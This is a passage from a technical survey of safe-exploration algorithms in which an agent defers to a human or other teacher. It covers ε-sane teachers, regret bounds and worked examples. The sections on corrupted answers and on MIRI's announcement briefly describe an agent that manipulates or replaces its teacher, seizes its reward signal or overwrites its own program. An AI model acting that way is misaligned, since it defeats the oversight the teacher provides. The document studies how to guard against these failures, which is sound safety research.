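Adding a teacher can therefore both improve performance and weaken safety. If nine operators never open a certain valve under pressure and the tenth does, the guarantee about the valve ends when the tenth operator first does so. That operator will get the opportunity, because the agent explores by handing control to a randomly chosen teacher. If all ten are equally likely to be chosen, the tenth has an 88% chance of getting at least one turn in 20 handovers. A designer who wants the safety guarantee should leave out anyone whose habits the agent must not acquire, however good their results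 are.

### Safe teachers who perform badly

A teacher can be good enough even if it is much worse than the agent should become. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) introduced a condition that separates safety from skill, and Kosoy's 2019 paper uses a slightly different version. It applies to an MDP with finitely many states, where the agent can see its rewards.

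Let A⁰(s) be the set of actions in state s that preserve the best long-run average reward available from there. Let A*(s) be the set of actions that are optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. In Kosoy's 2019 definition, a teacher with policy υ is ε-sane if two conditions hold in every state s:

1. υ only ever takes actions in A⁰(s).
2. Some action a in A*(s) has υ(a | s) > ε.

The first condition lets the teacher waste time but not cause lasting loss. A detour of ten steps is acceptable because it doesn't change the average reward over a very long run. Scratching a camera lens is not acceptable if the scratch lowers the reward from 1 to 0.99 at every later step. The teacher must therefore do more than stay alive. The condition also applies in every state, including those the teacher would never have reached alone.

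The second condition can be very weak. With ε = 0.01, the teacher may take an action other than the best one almost 99% of the time.

A teacher can meet this condition with little skill. In one of Kosoy's examples, the teacher picks at random among safe actions in a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which the agent chooses among the same actions at every step and its choices have no later effects. This teacher is ε-sane as long as ε is below 1 divided by the number of actions. Suppose there are ten actions, one of which earns 1 point while the others earn nothing. The random teacher earns 0.1 points per step on average, and so does an agent that always defers. But within 50 answers, there is a 99.5% chance that the teacher takes the best action at least once. The agent then learns that this action is safe and earns 1 point, and can take it from then on.

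The agent learns which actions are safe from the teacher and which are good from the rewards. The second condition is necessary because an action that the teacher never takes could be the best one or a trap, and the agent can't safely find out which. When both conditions hold, the agent's reward approaches that of the best policy for the environment, so the agent can far outperform the teacher.

An unskilled teacher makes learning slower. Kosoy's 2019 bound on regret grows with (1/ε + |A|)^(1/4) and the bound on the number of questions with (1/ε + |A|)^(3/4), where |A| is the number of actions. With ten actions, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the regret bound by about 2.7 and the bound on questions by about 19. The agent also needs some knowledge of the teacher, because its finite list of hypotheses pairs each candidate environment with a candidate teacher policy, and the true pair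 must be on the list.

### Teachers whose best action is their most likely one

If the agent can't see its rewards, a random teacher is useless, because the teacher's choices are the only evidence of what is good. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2017) studied this harder setting a few months before the ε-sane condition was introduced. The teacher knows both the environment and the reward function, and the agent knows neither. Kosoy assumes that the teacher's most likely action is always an optimal one, and that the worse an action is, the less likely the teacher is to take it.

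Let V be the best value the agent can still achieve, and let Q(a) be the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If no corruption of the teacher is possible, the condition is

P(a) ≤ e^(−β(V − Q(a))) × P(most likely action),

where P(a) is the probability that the teacher takes a. The number β measures how reliably the teacher prefers better actions. For an effective horizon of t steps, β must grow faster than t^(2/3).

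Kosoy gave an example with three actions in the discussion below the essay. Action 0 leads to a trap, action 1 earns nothing for one step, and action 2 earns 1 point. Let t be a million and β be 100,000, which is ten times t^(2/3). Taking action 1 loses about a millionth of the total value, so the teacher may take it nearly as often as action 2, with a probability of up to 47.5% against 52.5% for action 2. Action 0 loses all the value, so its probability is at most e^(−100,000), which is effectively zero.

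This teacher earns little more than half of the possible reward, but the agent can do much better. In 10,000 answers, the agent will see action 2 about 5,250 times and action 1 about 4,750 times, and chance typically shifts these counts by only about 50. It can then take the more frequent action forever. If β were only 10,000, the expected counts would be 5,025 and 4,975, and the agent could easily choose the wrong action. Since the number of questions in this example grows like t^(2/3), the teacher's preference has to be strong enough to be detectable from that many answers.

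Kosoy calls the ε-sane condition much weaker than the inverse setting's condition. It allows the teacher to prefer a bad action as long as the action is safe. The regret bound is worse, growing like T^(3/4) instead of T^(2/3). Over a million steps, ignoring constant factors, that is about 31,600 points instead of 10,000. Neither condition implies the other, though, because the inverse setting tolerates a tiny probability that the teacher takes a fatal action, while the ε-sane condition requires that probability to be zero.

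The table compares the conditions. Those on the teacher's quality become stricter from top to bottom, apart from this last exception.

| Source | What the teacher must do | What the agent must know about the teacher | Does the agent use rewards? | What the agent achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Follow one fixed, non-random policy, good or bad | A limited policy class | No | Matches the teacher |
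| Cohen and Hutter | Avoid whatever the agent must avoid | A countable list of candidate policies | Yes | Matches the teacher or does better |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | The same, for each of one or more teachers | Nothing | Yes | Matches the best teacher or does better |
| Kosoy, 2019 | Never cause lasting loss, and sometimes take an optimal action | A finite list of environments paired with teacher policies | Yes | Approaches the best policy |
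| Kosoy, inverse setting | Take an optimal action more often than any worse one | A countable list that also covers the reward function | No | Approaches the best policy |

### Teachers who slip

Kosoy's 2019 theorem doesn't apply if the teacher takes a fatal action with probability 1 in 10,000 in even one state, because such a teacher is not ε-sane for any ε. A human teacher might not meet this condition, since people sometimes press the wrong button.

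The risk adds up quickly. If each answer independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being fatal, the chance of at least one fatal answer in 10,000 questions is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

| Number of questions | Fatal slip in 1 of 10,000 answers | Fatal slip in 1 of 1,000,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% |

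The risk of a fatal answer from the teacher depends on how many questions the agent asks, not on how many steps it takes. An agent that asks the less careful teacher 100 questions in a million steps has only a 1% chance of getting a fatal answer. Asking more often is not always safer, because each question replaces the risk of a mistake by the agent with the risk of a mistake by the teacher.

A commenter on *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argued that the agent's regret must be linear. The commenter reasoned that the teacher takes every action, including fatal ones, with positive probability, so an agent that relies on it has a positive probability of falling into a trap and losing a fixed share of all future reward.

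Kosoy replied that the conclusion holds for one fixed agent and one fixed teacher over longer and longer runs. If p is the probability of a trap, regret over t steps is at least proportional to p × t. Her theorem instead considers a different agent and a different teacher for each run length t. The probability of a trap, p(t), goes to zero as t grows, so p(t) × t grows more slowly than t. Plaut and colleagues likewise design an agent for a particular run length.

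The reply settles the mathematical question, but it doesn't help a designer whose teacher is a person. In Kosoy's three-action example, the teacher's probability of taking the fatal action must fall faster than e^(−t^(2/3)), which is below 1 in 10^200 for a horizon of 10,000 steps. Human teachers come nowhere near this, even though people take more care when more is at stake and a second person checking each answer might reduce the error rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. A designer who uses the theorem with a human teacher is in effect assuming that the teacher never makes a fatal mistake.

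Regret measured against the teacher doesn't count the teacher's own mistakes. Suppose a teacher has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin at each step, and an agent asks and obeys at every step. Each step earns 1 point until ruin and nothing afterwards. Over 10,000 steps, the teacher and the agent would each earn about 6,320 points on average and have a 37% chance of surviving. The agent's regret is zero against the teacher but about 3,680 against a policy that never causes ruin.

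The theorem of Plaut and colleagues doesn't cover random mistakes by the teacher, because it assumes the teacher always gives the same answer in the same state. But such a teacher may still make a fatal mistake every time one rare situation comes up, and an agent that copies the mistake has no regret. Before relying on such a regret bound, a designer should estimate how often the teacher alone would cause a disaster.

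### Delay, change and blind spots

In all these protocols, the teacher answers before the next step happens. Plaut and colleagues mention a backup driver in an automated car as a possible teacher. If the driver takes three seconds to understand the situation, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 90 metres in that time. If answers can be late, the agent needs a safe action to take while it waits, such as slowing down, and the theorems don't provide one.

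Ebtekar and Cohen relax this requirement slightly. When their agent loses confidence in its own plans, any of its teachers may take over, so one of them can be absent. For exploration, however, a teacher must do more than give a single answer. A randomly chosen teacher controls the agent for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps in a row, which is about 230 steps at step one million if γ is 0.99.

Teachers also change as they get tired, learn from experience or go home at the end of a shift. The theorems of Plaut and colleagues and Kosoy's 2019 theorem assume that the teacher's policy depends only on the current state, although Kosoy's teacher may choose at random. Cohen and Hutter, Ebtekar and Cohen, and Kosoy in the inverse setting let the policy depend on the whole history, so a teacher who becomes careless after a hundred questions still counts as following a single policy. This removes a mathematical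 obstacle but doesn't make the careless answers safer.

A teacher may also see less than the decision requires. A remote operator watching blurred video may miss a stairwell and steer a robot towards it. A teacher who perceives more than the agent also causes trouble. If the operator reacts to a sound that the robot can't hear, the operator will give different answers in what looks to the robot like the same state. Plaut and colleagues list the assumption of full observability among the limits of their result. Cohen and Hutter, and Ebtekar and Cohen, don't assume that what the agent observes at one step describes its whole situation.

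Even a teacher who sees everything may be wrong about how the world works. In the inverse setting, Kosoy also considers a teacher who is uncertain about the environment and acts well given their beliefs. If the agent treats these beliefs as well calibrated, it learns to do as well as possible by the teacher's estimate. Suppose the teacher is 99% sure that a bridge will hold. Crossing earns full reward if the bridge holds and nothing if it collapses, while staying behind earns 90% of full reward. By the teacher's estimate, the expected reward for crossing is 99% of full reward, so an agent that learns from this teacher will cross. If the bridge collapses, the agent gets nothing but has still met its guarantee. Kosoy argues that no method could guarantee more, for the same reason that an unaided agent can't be sure of avoiding the trap in her example with actions a and b.

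### Corrupted answers

An agent that learns from a teacher's answers also depends on the channel that carries them. Kosoy notes that someone could sabotage the connection between the teacher and the agent, manipulate the teacher, or replace the teacher. The agent itself might cause any of these. Her 2019 theorem and the work of Plaut and colleagues don't cover such cases, because they assume that every answer comes from the teacher's usual policy.

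Both of Kosoy's 2017 essays allow for corruption. In the inverse setting, it must be possible to avoid corruption for much longer than the effective horizon while still earning nearly all of the reward. The teacher must also act as if, after any corruption, the agent would do as much harm as it could. Kosoy considers this requirement much too strong, because by the time corruption occurs, the agent may have learned enough to notice it and carry on without the teacher.

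For the ε-sane teacher, Kosoy divides states into corrupt and uncorrupt ones. In a corrupt state, neither the teacher's answers nor the rewards are reliable. The agent starts in an uncorrupt state. In uncorrupt states, the teacher must meet the usual two conditions and never take an action that could lead to a corrupt state. The agent must always have a nearly optimal action that is certain to avoid corruption. Candidate environments in which the same state is uncorrupt must also have the same reward in that state. Under these conditions, the agent's reward approaches the optimum at the same rate as without corruption.

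These conditions are hard to meet in practice. Suppose doctors answer an agent's questions on a shared tablet, and one of them leaves it unlocked. If a visitor could answer in the doctor's place, the doctor has taken an action that can lead to a corrupt state. Kosoy herself calls the requirement unrealistic for people. She adds that it rules out using AI to prevent catastrophes that the teacher can't prevent, because it assumes the teacher can already avoid every catastrophe. A later generalization of the setting allows a small probability that the teacher causes lasting loss or enters a corrupt state.

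The safety theorems for unprecedented events show that if no teacher has ever tampered with the channel, and tampering is a simple enough event, the agent will probably not be the first to do it. Ebtekar and Cohen were concerned with a related danger, that a capable agent might seize control of its own reward signal. The theorems limit only what the agent does, so they don't prevent an outsider from sending false answers in the teacher's name. The designer still has to secure the connection and check who is answering.

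## Deferring with a finite list of possible environments

In every state, an ε-sane teacher avoids lasting loss and has a probability above ε of taking a long-run optimal action. An agent with such a teacher can learn the best policy if it starts with a finite list of possible environments that includes the true one. Kosoy (2019) calls this setting delegative reinforcement learning and gives an algorithm for it, with bounds on both the regret and the number of questions the agent asks the teacher.

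Each of the N hypotheses on the list pairs a possible environment with a possible teacher policy. The environments all have the same actions, starting state, reward in each state and finite set of states, and differ only in where the actions lead. For example, a robot knows from the start that the bottom of the stairwell earns nothing, but it doesn't know which corridor ends there. Before its first step, the agent gives each hypothesis probability 1/N.

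### The algorithm

The designer first works out a best policy for each hypothesis. If several actions are optimal in the long run, the policy uses one that the teacher in that hypothesis takes with a probability above ε. The designer also chooses an interval length m and a small probability η. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. At the start of each interval of m steps, pick a hypothesis at random, according to the current probabilities.
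2. At each step, look up the best action for the current state under the picked hypothesis. This is the intended action.
3. Check the intended action against every hypothesis still on the list. If the teacher would never take it in this state under one of them, defer. Otherwise, take it.
4. Observe the next state and, after deferring, the teacher's action. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
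5. Drop every hypothesis whose probability is now below η, and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1.

If the agent drops the picked hypothesis in the middle of an interval, it has no intended action until the next interval starts. Until then, it takes any action that the teacher might take under every remaining hypothesis, and it defers if there is no such action.

Researchers call the random choice in step 1 posterior sampling. It makes the agent follow likely hypotheses often and unlikely ones rarely, so the agent needs no separate phase of random exploration. The agent keeps the same hypothesis for m steps because a policy may take a while to produce reward.

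Step 3 protects the agent from traps. If the true hypothesis is still on the list and an ε-sane teacher might take an action under that hypothesis, the action is safe, even if the agent has never seen anyone take it.

The check depends on probabilities that are exactly zero. Statisticians often give every outcome a small positive probability so that no observation is impossible. If a designer did this here, by giving the teacher a one-in-a-billion chance of taking each action, no action would have probability zero, so the agent would never defer and the protection would be lost.

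In Step 5, the agent stops asking about an action once the hypotheses under which that action is fatal have become very unlikely. This is a calculated risk, because the agent may drop the true hypothesis.

### Two examples by hand

For Kosoy's trap with actions a and b, the list has two hypotheses: "b is fatal and the teacher takes a" and "a is fatal and the teacher takes b". Each starts with probability ½.

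Suppose b is fatal, but the agent picks the hypothesis that a is fatal, so it intends to take b. Under the other hypothesis, the teacher never takes b, so the agent defers. The teacher takes a, which it would never do if a were fatal. The wrong hypothesis drops to probability 0, and the agent takes a from then on. If the agent had picked the true hypothesis, it would also have deferred, because its intended action a would have failed the same check, so in both cases it defers once and loses nothing.

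One answer from an imperfect teacher may not be enough. Suppose a robot earns half a point per step in a hallway. Action a keeps it there, and action b opens a door to either a treasure room, where it earns 1 point per step forever, or a pit, where it earns nothing forever. If the door leads to the treasure room, the teacher opens it with probability 30% at each step and otherwise waits. If the door leads to the pit, the teacher always waits. This teacher is ε-sane for ε = 0.25, because waiting in the hallway doesn't reduce the average reward over a very long run. Let η be 0.05.

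When the robot picks the pit hypothesis, it waits for the whole interval without asking, because the teacher might wait under both hypotheses. It learns nothing from this, since waiting has the same effect in both environments. When the robot picks the treasure hypothesis, it intends to open the door, finds that the teacher would never do so if there were a pit, and defers. If the teacher opens the door, the robot is in the treasure room. If the teacher waits, the probability of treasure falls from 50% to 41%, because waiting was certain under the pit hypothesis and only 70% likely under the other. After n answers of "wait", the probability is

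0.7ⁿ / (1 + 0.7ⁿ).

The probability of the treasure hypothesis is 5.4% after eight answers and 3.9% after nine. The robot therefore drops the hypothesis after the ninth answer and stays in the hallway permanently. This is the right decision if there is a pit. If there is a treasure room, the teacher has a 0.7⁹ ≈ 4% chance of waiting nine times in a row, in which case the robot loses half of its possible reward.

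With η = 0.001, the robot would need 20 answers before giving up, and the chance of missing the treasure would fall to 0.08%. Here the wrong decision only makes the robot too cautious, but with another list of environments, the agent could wrongly drop the only hypothesis under which a certain action is fatal.

### Why the agent stops asking

The proof uses entropy to measure the agent's uncertainty. For N equally likely hypotheses, the entropy is ln N, which is 0.69 for two hypotheses and 2.3 for ten. It is zero when only one hypothesis remains. If every question reduces the entropy by at least some fixed amount on average, the expected number of questions is at most ln N divided by that amount.

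Suppose the agent defers because its intended action failed the check. Under the hypothesis it picked, the teacher takes this action with a probability above ε. Under some other hypothesis, the teacher never takes it. Both hypotheses have a probability of at least η, or the agent would have dropped them. Now consider the overall probability that the agent gives to the teacher taking the intended action. It can't be close to zero and close to ε at the same time, so it differs noticeably from the prediction of at least one of the two hypotheses. The teacher's answer is therefore evidence about that hypothesis. Kosoy shows that the expected information is at least

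η × ln(1 + ε(1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1)),

which is about 0.37 × ηε when ε is small.

The agent may also defer because it has dropped the picked hypothesis and can't find an action that is safe under all the others. In that case, every action is one the teacher would never take under at least one remaining hypothesis, so whatever the teacher does rules out at least one hypothesis completely.

Dividing ln N by the minimum information per question gives an upper bound of order ln N/(ηε) on the expected number of questions. In the door example, where ε is 0.25 and η is 0.05, each question yields at least 0.005 nats of information on average, so the bound is about 138 questions. The robot actually asks at most nine. Its first question yields about 0.117 nats, because both hypotheses are still far above the minimum probability.

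The number of questions grows slowly with the length of the list. With ε = 0.25 and η = 0.001, the bound is about 23,000 questions for ten hypotheses and about 46,000 for a hundred.

This calculation assumes that the agent's probabilities are exactly those given by Bayes' rule, but dropping hypotheses changes them. Kosoy therefore first analyses an imaginary run in which the agent is told the true hypothesis whenever it would otherwise drop it. Each time the agent drops hypotheses, the true one is among them with probability at most η, and the agent can drop hypotheses at most N − 1 times. The imaginary and real runs therefore differ with a probability of order ηN.

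In the real run, an agent that has discarded the true hypothesis might keep asking questions forever. The theorem for real runs therefore bounds the probability of asking more than K questions, and part of this bound does not depend on K. The bounds so far are averages over the N hypotheses, each equally likely to be true.

### What the agent loses while learning

Total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so a regret of 0.05 means losing 5% of the highest possible total. Write H for the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). Averaged over the hypotheses, the regret is at most a constant C times

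ηN + t̄/m + √(m ln N/(Hη)) + (m ln N/(Hη²)) × (1/ε + |A|),

where |A| is the number of actions and t̄ measures how costly recoverable mistakes are.

The term ηN accounts for the possibility that the agent drops the true hypothesis. The proof assumes nothing about what happens afterwards and counts all the reward as lost.

The term t̄/m accounts for the loss from ending each interval in a worse state. If the robot follows a wrong hypothesis into the wrong room and needs ten steps to get back, it loses about ten of a possible H points, or 10/H of the total. In general, such a mistake loses about t/H, where t is the largest rate at which the best achievable value from any state changes with the discount factor. For the robot, t is about 10. Discounting makes all but about the first H/m intervals negligible, so the total loss is of order t̄/m, where t̄ is the average of t over the hypotheses.

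Kosoy relates t to how quickly the best policy settles into its long-run behaviour. If the distance from that behaviour falls as Fλⁿ after n steps, and the behaviour repeats every P steps or fewer, t is at most F(1 + λ)/(1 − λ) + P. With F = 1, λ = 0.9 and P = 1, the bound is 20.

The square root comes from intervals in which the agent follows a wrong hypothesis. When this lowers the agent's reward, the reward it receives is also evidence that the hypothesis is wrong. If d is the expected shortfall in average reward during the interval, the agent gains at least 2ηd² in information. With η = 0.01 and d = 0.1, this is at least 0.0002. An agent with ten hypotheses starts with an entropy of 2.3, so it can go through at most about 11,500 such intervals.

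The last term covers intervals that contain questions. The teacher may choose poorly, so the proof treats the whole interval as lost, a loss of m/H of the total reward. The number of questions is of order ln N/(ηε). Another factor of 1/η appears because the proof depends on how often the agent would ask if it had picked the true hypothesis, and the agent may pick this hypothesis with a probability as low as η.

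The designer has to balance these losses. A smaller η makes the agent less likely to discard the true hypothesis, but it also makes the agent ask more questions. With longer intervals, the agent changes plans less often but stays with a wrong hypothesis for longer. The table shows the four terms for an effective horizon of 10⁸, without the factors that don't depend on η, m or H.

| η | m | Dropping the truth | Changing plans | Wrong hypotheses | Questions |
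|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1 |

The terms are equal when η is proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and m to (1 − γ)^(−1/4), as in the top row. Each term is then of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of questions is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Because η and m both depend on γ, the designer must choose the effective horizon before the run starts.

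### The bound in numbers

Kosoy's Corollary 1 uses this balance and applies to every hypothesis on the list, not only to their average. If γ is close enough to 1, the regret is less than

C × Ξ × (1 − γ)^(1/4), where Ξ = (N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + |A|) × (t̄ + 1))^(1/4).

With ε = 0.25, two actions and t̄ = 1, Ξ is about 4.8 for two hypotheses and about 72.5 for ten. An effective horizon of 10⁸ multiplies both values by 0.01.

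| N | Ξ | Regret bound for H = 10⁸ | H needed for a bound of 0.05 × C | Expected questions for H = 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 | 0.048 × C | 9 × 10⁷ | at most 580 |
| 10 | 72.5 | 0.725 × C | 4 × 10¹² | at most 3,200 |
| 100 | 2,730 | 27 × C | 9 × 10¹⁸ | at most 17,000 |

The last column uses the explicit bound from the imaginary run, averaged over the hypotheses, with the η from Kosoy's proof. For ten hypotheses, η is about 0.007 and an interval lasts 28 steps. 3,200 questions would be only about 0.003% of the steps in the effective horizon.

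The regret is harder to judge because Kosoy proves that one constant C works for every list, teacher and environment but doesn't give its value. Since regret can't exceed 1, the bound for ten hypotheses is informative at this horizon only if C is below about 1.4. The corollary shows a designer how the bound changes with the horizon or the length of the list, but the designer would have to work through the proof to find C before calculating a guaranteed percentage.

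Ignoring the logarithm, the regret bound grows as N^1.5. A designer who considers all ten hypotheses equally likely can use the bound on regret averaged over them, which is 0.0725 × C, a tenth as large.

Lists can become very long when several things are uncertain at once. Suppose a building has ten doors with two buttons each, and one button at each door locks the robot in forever. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. With the other numbers unchanged, Ξ is about 99,000, and a bound of 0.05 × C would require an effective horizon of about 10²⁵ steps.

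If the teacher always pressed the safe button in this building, the algorithm would need only ten questions, as long as η was below 1/1,024. The robot would defer the first time it reached each door, and each answer would eliminate half of the remaining hypotheses. The bound is so much worse because it depends on the length of the list and doesn't take into account that the doors are separate problems. Kosoy expects that bounds in terms of the number of states and actions are possible, but leaves them for later work.

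Corollary 1 contains no factor for the number of states, although Plaut and colleagues write that the paper's regret bound grows linearly with it. The number matters only indirectly, because a larger environment may need a longer list or have a larger t̄.

The list must also include the true environment. If every hypothesis wrongly implies that the teacher might press the left button at the seventh door, the robot will press it without asking. The agent asks only when its hypotheses disagree about what is safe, so a designer who shortens the list to improve the bound may remove the hypotheses that would have made it ask.

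### Earlier forum results

Kosoy developed these results in a series of forum essays. The agent in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* estimates each action's expected loss compared with the best action, rather than looking for actions that the teacher would never take. It defers if every action has an expected loss of more than 1/(β × t^(1/3)), where t is the effective horizon and β is the teacher's reliability.

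A commenter explained the exponent by considering thresholds of the form 1/(β × t^(1/x)). The agent acts alone on most of about t steps, losing at most about t^(1−1/x)/β in total. It defers about t^(2/x) times, losing about 1/β each time. The two total losses are equal when x is 3, at about t^(2/3)/β each. They go to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3), which is the essay's condition on the teacher.

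For example, let t be a million and β be 100,000. With x = 3, the agent defers about 10,000 times, and deferring and acting alone each reduce the total value by about 10%. With x = 2, acting alone would reduce it by only about 1%, but the estimated number of deferrals rises to a million, so the agent might defer at every step.

The algorithm in Kosoy's October 2017 essay, which introduced the ε-sane teacher, already combines posterior sampling with deferring and dropping unlikely hypotheses. Its regret is also of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), or T^(3/4) over T steps without the scaling. The essay gives only the dependence on γ. The 2019 paper adds the explicit dependence on N, ε, the number of actions and t̄, which shows that doubling the length of the list raises the regret bound far more than doubling the number of actions.

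Both 2017 essays also cover infinite lists, if the designer can number the hypotheses. The regret still goes to zero as the horizon grows, but no single rate holds for all the hypotheses. In the argument, the agent considers more of the list as the horizon gets longer, so it may not consider a true hypothesis far down the list until the horizon is extremely long.

Michael Cohen asked in a comment on the October essay whether its result covers only ergodic environments, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. He had found a line in the proofs that assumes all states are reachable from the starting state, and he worried that discarding the unreachable states might leave only one. If he were right, the theorem would exclude traps and have little value.

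The line doesn't have this effect, because it requires a path from the start to every state but not a path back. In the door example, the robot can reach the pit from the hallway, so the pit stays in the model even though the robot can never leave it. The agent never visits states it can't reach from the start, so discarding them changes nothing. The line is also part of the proof about corrupted teachers, not the main theorem.

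Cohen also questioned the essay's remark that standard regret bounds apply only to episodic learning. He had a point, because well-known bounds exist for a single run in an environment where every mistake is recoverable. The 2019 paper more accurately describes earlier work as either episodic or limited to environments without traps.

*New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported Kosoy's work, mentions results that the paper itself leaves out. In one variant, the agent can prevent catastrophes that the teacher couldn't prevent alone. The announcement also notes that the protection from traps extends to harmful changes an agent might make to itself. If overwriting its own program would permanently reduce the agent's reward, that counts as a trap, and an ε-sane teacher would never do it. MIRI acknowledges that the models still make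 many unrealistic assumptions.

### Asking for roll-outs

In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019), the agent can ask for roll-outs of many steps instead of single actions. It specifies the policy for each roll-out and uses the result to choose its own actions.

The teacher doesn't need to know which actions are good, but someone has to find out what happens when the agent's policy is followed, and it may lead into a trap. In practice, this requires a simulator or an expendable copy of the system. An ε-sane teacher for a spacecraft needs neither and only has to be able to fly it without causing lasting damage.

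In a large class of environments with irreversible actions, the algorithm's regret is of order √T after T steps, and its roll-outs contain only about log T steps in total. The paper calls this quantity active regret. Ignoring constants, √T is 1,000 points over a million steps, while Kosoy's rate of T^(3/4) gives about 31,600.

A simplified case shows why so few roll-out steps can be enough. Suppose a robot must choose between two corridors and can never come back. Each step has a 60% chance of earning a point in one corridor and a 50% chance in the other, but the robot doesn't know which is which. It asks for n steps of roll-out in each corridor and enters the one that earned more. By a standard inequality, its chance of choosing wrongly is at most e^(−n × 0.1²). For a run of a million steps, n = 691 makes this chance at most 1 in 1,000. A wrong choice loses 100,000 points on average, so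 the expected regret is at most 100 points. For a run of 10¹² steps, doubling n to 1,382 keeps the expected regret within a tenth of √T.

The number of steps depends heavily on the difference between the corridors. If the chances were 51% and 50%, the robot would need about 69,000 steps of roll-out in each corridor to be equally sure. It couldn't choose at random either, because a wrong choice would still lose 10,000 points over a million steps, which is ten times √T.

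Plaut and colleagues note that the paper's regret bound also depends on a parameter, γ*, whose value varies from one environment to another. A designer who doesn't know γ* can't tell how long a run must be before the √T rate becomes useful.

Maillard and colleagues tested the algorithm, which could request roll-outs, in small grid worlds with irreversible moves. It did better than R-Max and UCRL, two standard methods that explore by assuming that unfamiliar actions may be highly rewarding. That assumption is sensible if the agent can always turn back.

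## Deferring when no situation repeats exactly

Kosoy's algorithm needs a finite list of complete environments. Nobody could write such a list for a program that reads X-rays or for a vehicle in traffic, where the same state almost never comes up twice. Plaut and colleagues designed their 2025 algorithm for this case. A state is a list of n numbers, and there may be infinitely many states. The agent has no model of where its actions lead. It relies on a known policy class that contains the teacher's policy, and on local generalization, the assumption that the teacher's action in one state is nearly as good in a nearby one.

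### The distance rule

The algorithm has two parts. The first is a default learner, an ordinary learning algorithm that predicts the teacher's action and would be good enough if no mistake could do lasting harm. The second is a rule for deciding when the agent may act on the prediction. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. The learner proposes an action for the current state.
2. Among its stored questions, the agent looks for the nearest one that the teacher answered with the proposed action.
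3. If that question is within a distance ε, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. If it is further away, or there is none, the agent asks the teacher, takes the teacher's action, and stores the state with the answer.

At every step, with probability k/T, the agent also asks the teacher and gives the answer to the learner as training data.

Suppose a warehouse robot observes only the tilt of its load, on a scale from 0 to 1. The teacher carries on if the tilt is below 0.60 and stops otherwise. Let ε be 0.05. The robot has stored three questions, in which the teacher carried on at 0.20 and 0.58 and stopped at 0.70.

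| Tilt | Proposed action | Nearest question with that answer | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | Carry on | 0.20 | Carries on |
| 0.40 | Carry on | 0.58, too far away | Asks, then carries on |
| 0.62 | Carry on | 0.58 | Carries on, though the teacher would stop |
| 0.72 | Carry on | 0.58, too far away | Asks, then stops |

In the last row, the robot has already asked at a very close tilt, 0.70, but the teacher stopped there, so that response is no evidence that carrying on is safe. In the third row, the robot makes a mistake, but local generalization limits the harm because the teacher carried on at a tilt only 0.04 lower.

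The learner and the distance rule are both necessary. Without the distance rule, one of the learner's few mistakes could be fatal. The rule makes each mistake small, but enough small mistakes are also fatal, as in the impossibility proof for unrestricted policy classes.

### How random questions keep mistakes rare

Plaut and colleagues prove their guarantee with three reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for another. A reduction works for any algorithm that has the first guarantee, so a designer can replace the learner with a better one without redoing the proof.

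The first reduction starts with a learner that sees the teacher's answer after every step and makes at most R(T) mistakes on average in T steps. Now suppose it gets an answer only when the coin comes up heads, and ignores all other steps when it learns. The expected number of mistakes in the whole run is then at most

(T/k) × R(k).

The learner in effect goes through a shorter run of about k steps and makes at most R(k) mistakes in it. The coin toss doesn't depend on the state or the proposed action, so mistakes are just as frequent on the other steps. If the agent asks at random on one step in 30, the whole run contains about 30 times as many mistakes as those steps do. This conclusion would not follow for an agent that asked only when it was undecided, as in Clouse's early method, because it would never check its confident predictions.

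The learner must commit to its proposal before it sees the answer, which is why the agent ignores the teacher's answer to a random question in a familiar state and takes the proposed action. The bounds would still hold if the agent obeyed these answers too, because the proof requires only that the agent always take either the proposed action or the teacher's. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues used random questions this way in 2005, but their proof covered a single algorithm.

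R(k) can be very small because the teacher's policy is in the class. Suppose the class has 1,024 policies, and the learner follows the majority vote of the policies that agree with every answer so far. Each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining policies, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes, however long the run is. For a class of finite Littlestone dimension d, a learner with full feedback makes at most d mistakes. For a class of finite VC dimension d and σ-smooth inputs, the number of mistakes is of order d ln T + 1/σ. If no policy in the class agrees with all the answers, the usual bound is of order √T.

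In the VC case, Plaut and colleagues' learner uses a cover, a finite set of policies that closely approximates the whole class. For every policy in the class, the cover contains one that disagrees with it on at most a fraction 1/T of the states. The learner gives each policy in the cover a weight, and multiplies that weight by about 0.37 whenever the policy disagrees with an answer. It then picks an action at random, with probability proportional to the total weight of the policies that choose that action.

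For the robot, the cover could be a million cutoffs, each a millionth apart. Let the run last a million steps, with σ = 0.1 and about 31,600 random questions. The formula in the proof then allows

1.58 × (ln 1,000,000 + 0.3) ≈ 22

mistakes on the steps with random questions, and therefore about 700 in the whole run.

### How the distance rule limits the danger

The second reduction turns a small number of mistakes into a small total danger. The danger of a step is how much the agent's action lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with the teacher's action in the same state.

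If the agent asks because the state is unfamiliar, it takes the teacher's action and the danger is zero. If it takes a proposed action a in state s, it has stored a question about some state s′ within distance ε to which the teacher answered a. By local generalization,

μ(s, a) = μ(s, π(s′)) ≥ μ(s, π(s)) − Lε,

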